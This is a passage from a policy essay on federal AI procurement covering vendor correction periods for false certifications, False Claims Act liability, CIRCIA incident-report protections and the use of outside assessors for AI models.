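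A correction period would let a vendor fix an error without the correction counting as a confession of fraud. The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA for a similar provision, a reasonable time to remedy a violation before the government could terminate a contract. An agency might give a vendor ten working days from the discovery of an error to correct a certification, and agree not to treat a corrected certification as a breach. The period should start when anyone responsible for the test learns of the error, and should not cover statements that the signer knew were false. Otherwise a vendor could lie and correct the record only if someone noticed.

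An agency can use a contract to define what the vendor owes and when a statement counts as corrected, which affects whether a later invoice is misleading. Full protection for people who report incidents in good faith would need a law, because an agency can't repeal the False Claims Act or stop a relator from suing.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report certain cyber incidents, but it limits how those reports can be used against them. Schwarcz and colleagues note that submitting a report does not waive attorney-client privilege. The law also keeps the report out of evidence and bars lawsuits based solely on its submission. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who obtains the company's logs by other means can still use them.

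For AI incidents, NDIA's request is a better model than the Coalition for Government Procurement's. NDIA wanted to protect contractors whose initial and interim reports turn out to be incomplete. The coalition wanted to stop the government from using reported information in regulatory investigations, civil litigation, and proceedings to exclude a contractor from federal work. Under the coalition's rule, a vendor that had lied about its tests for a year could report the resulting incident and then object if the Justice Department tried to use the report against it. A narrower law could protect vendors from liability for errors they promptly correct, but not for knowing falsehoods.

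Outside assessment would reduce the need to trust the vendor's account. Under the software form, nobody at the company had to sign if it submitted a report from an approved assessor. That arrangement is convenient but leaves a gap, because an honest assessor can still rely on false information from the company. An AI vendor should have to sign a short statement that it gave the assessor the same model it sells to the agency and withheld none of the results the assessor requested. The approved assessors specialise in the security of networks and cloud services, so an agency would need to find others who know how to attack a language model.
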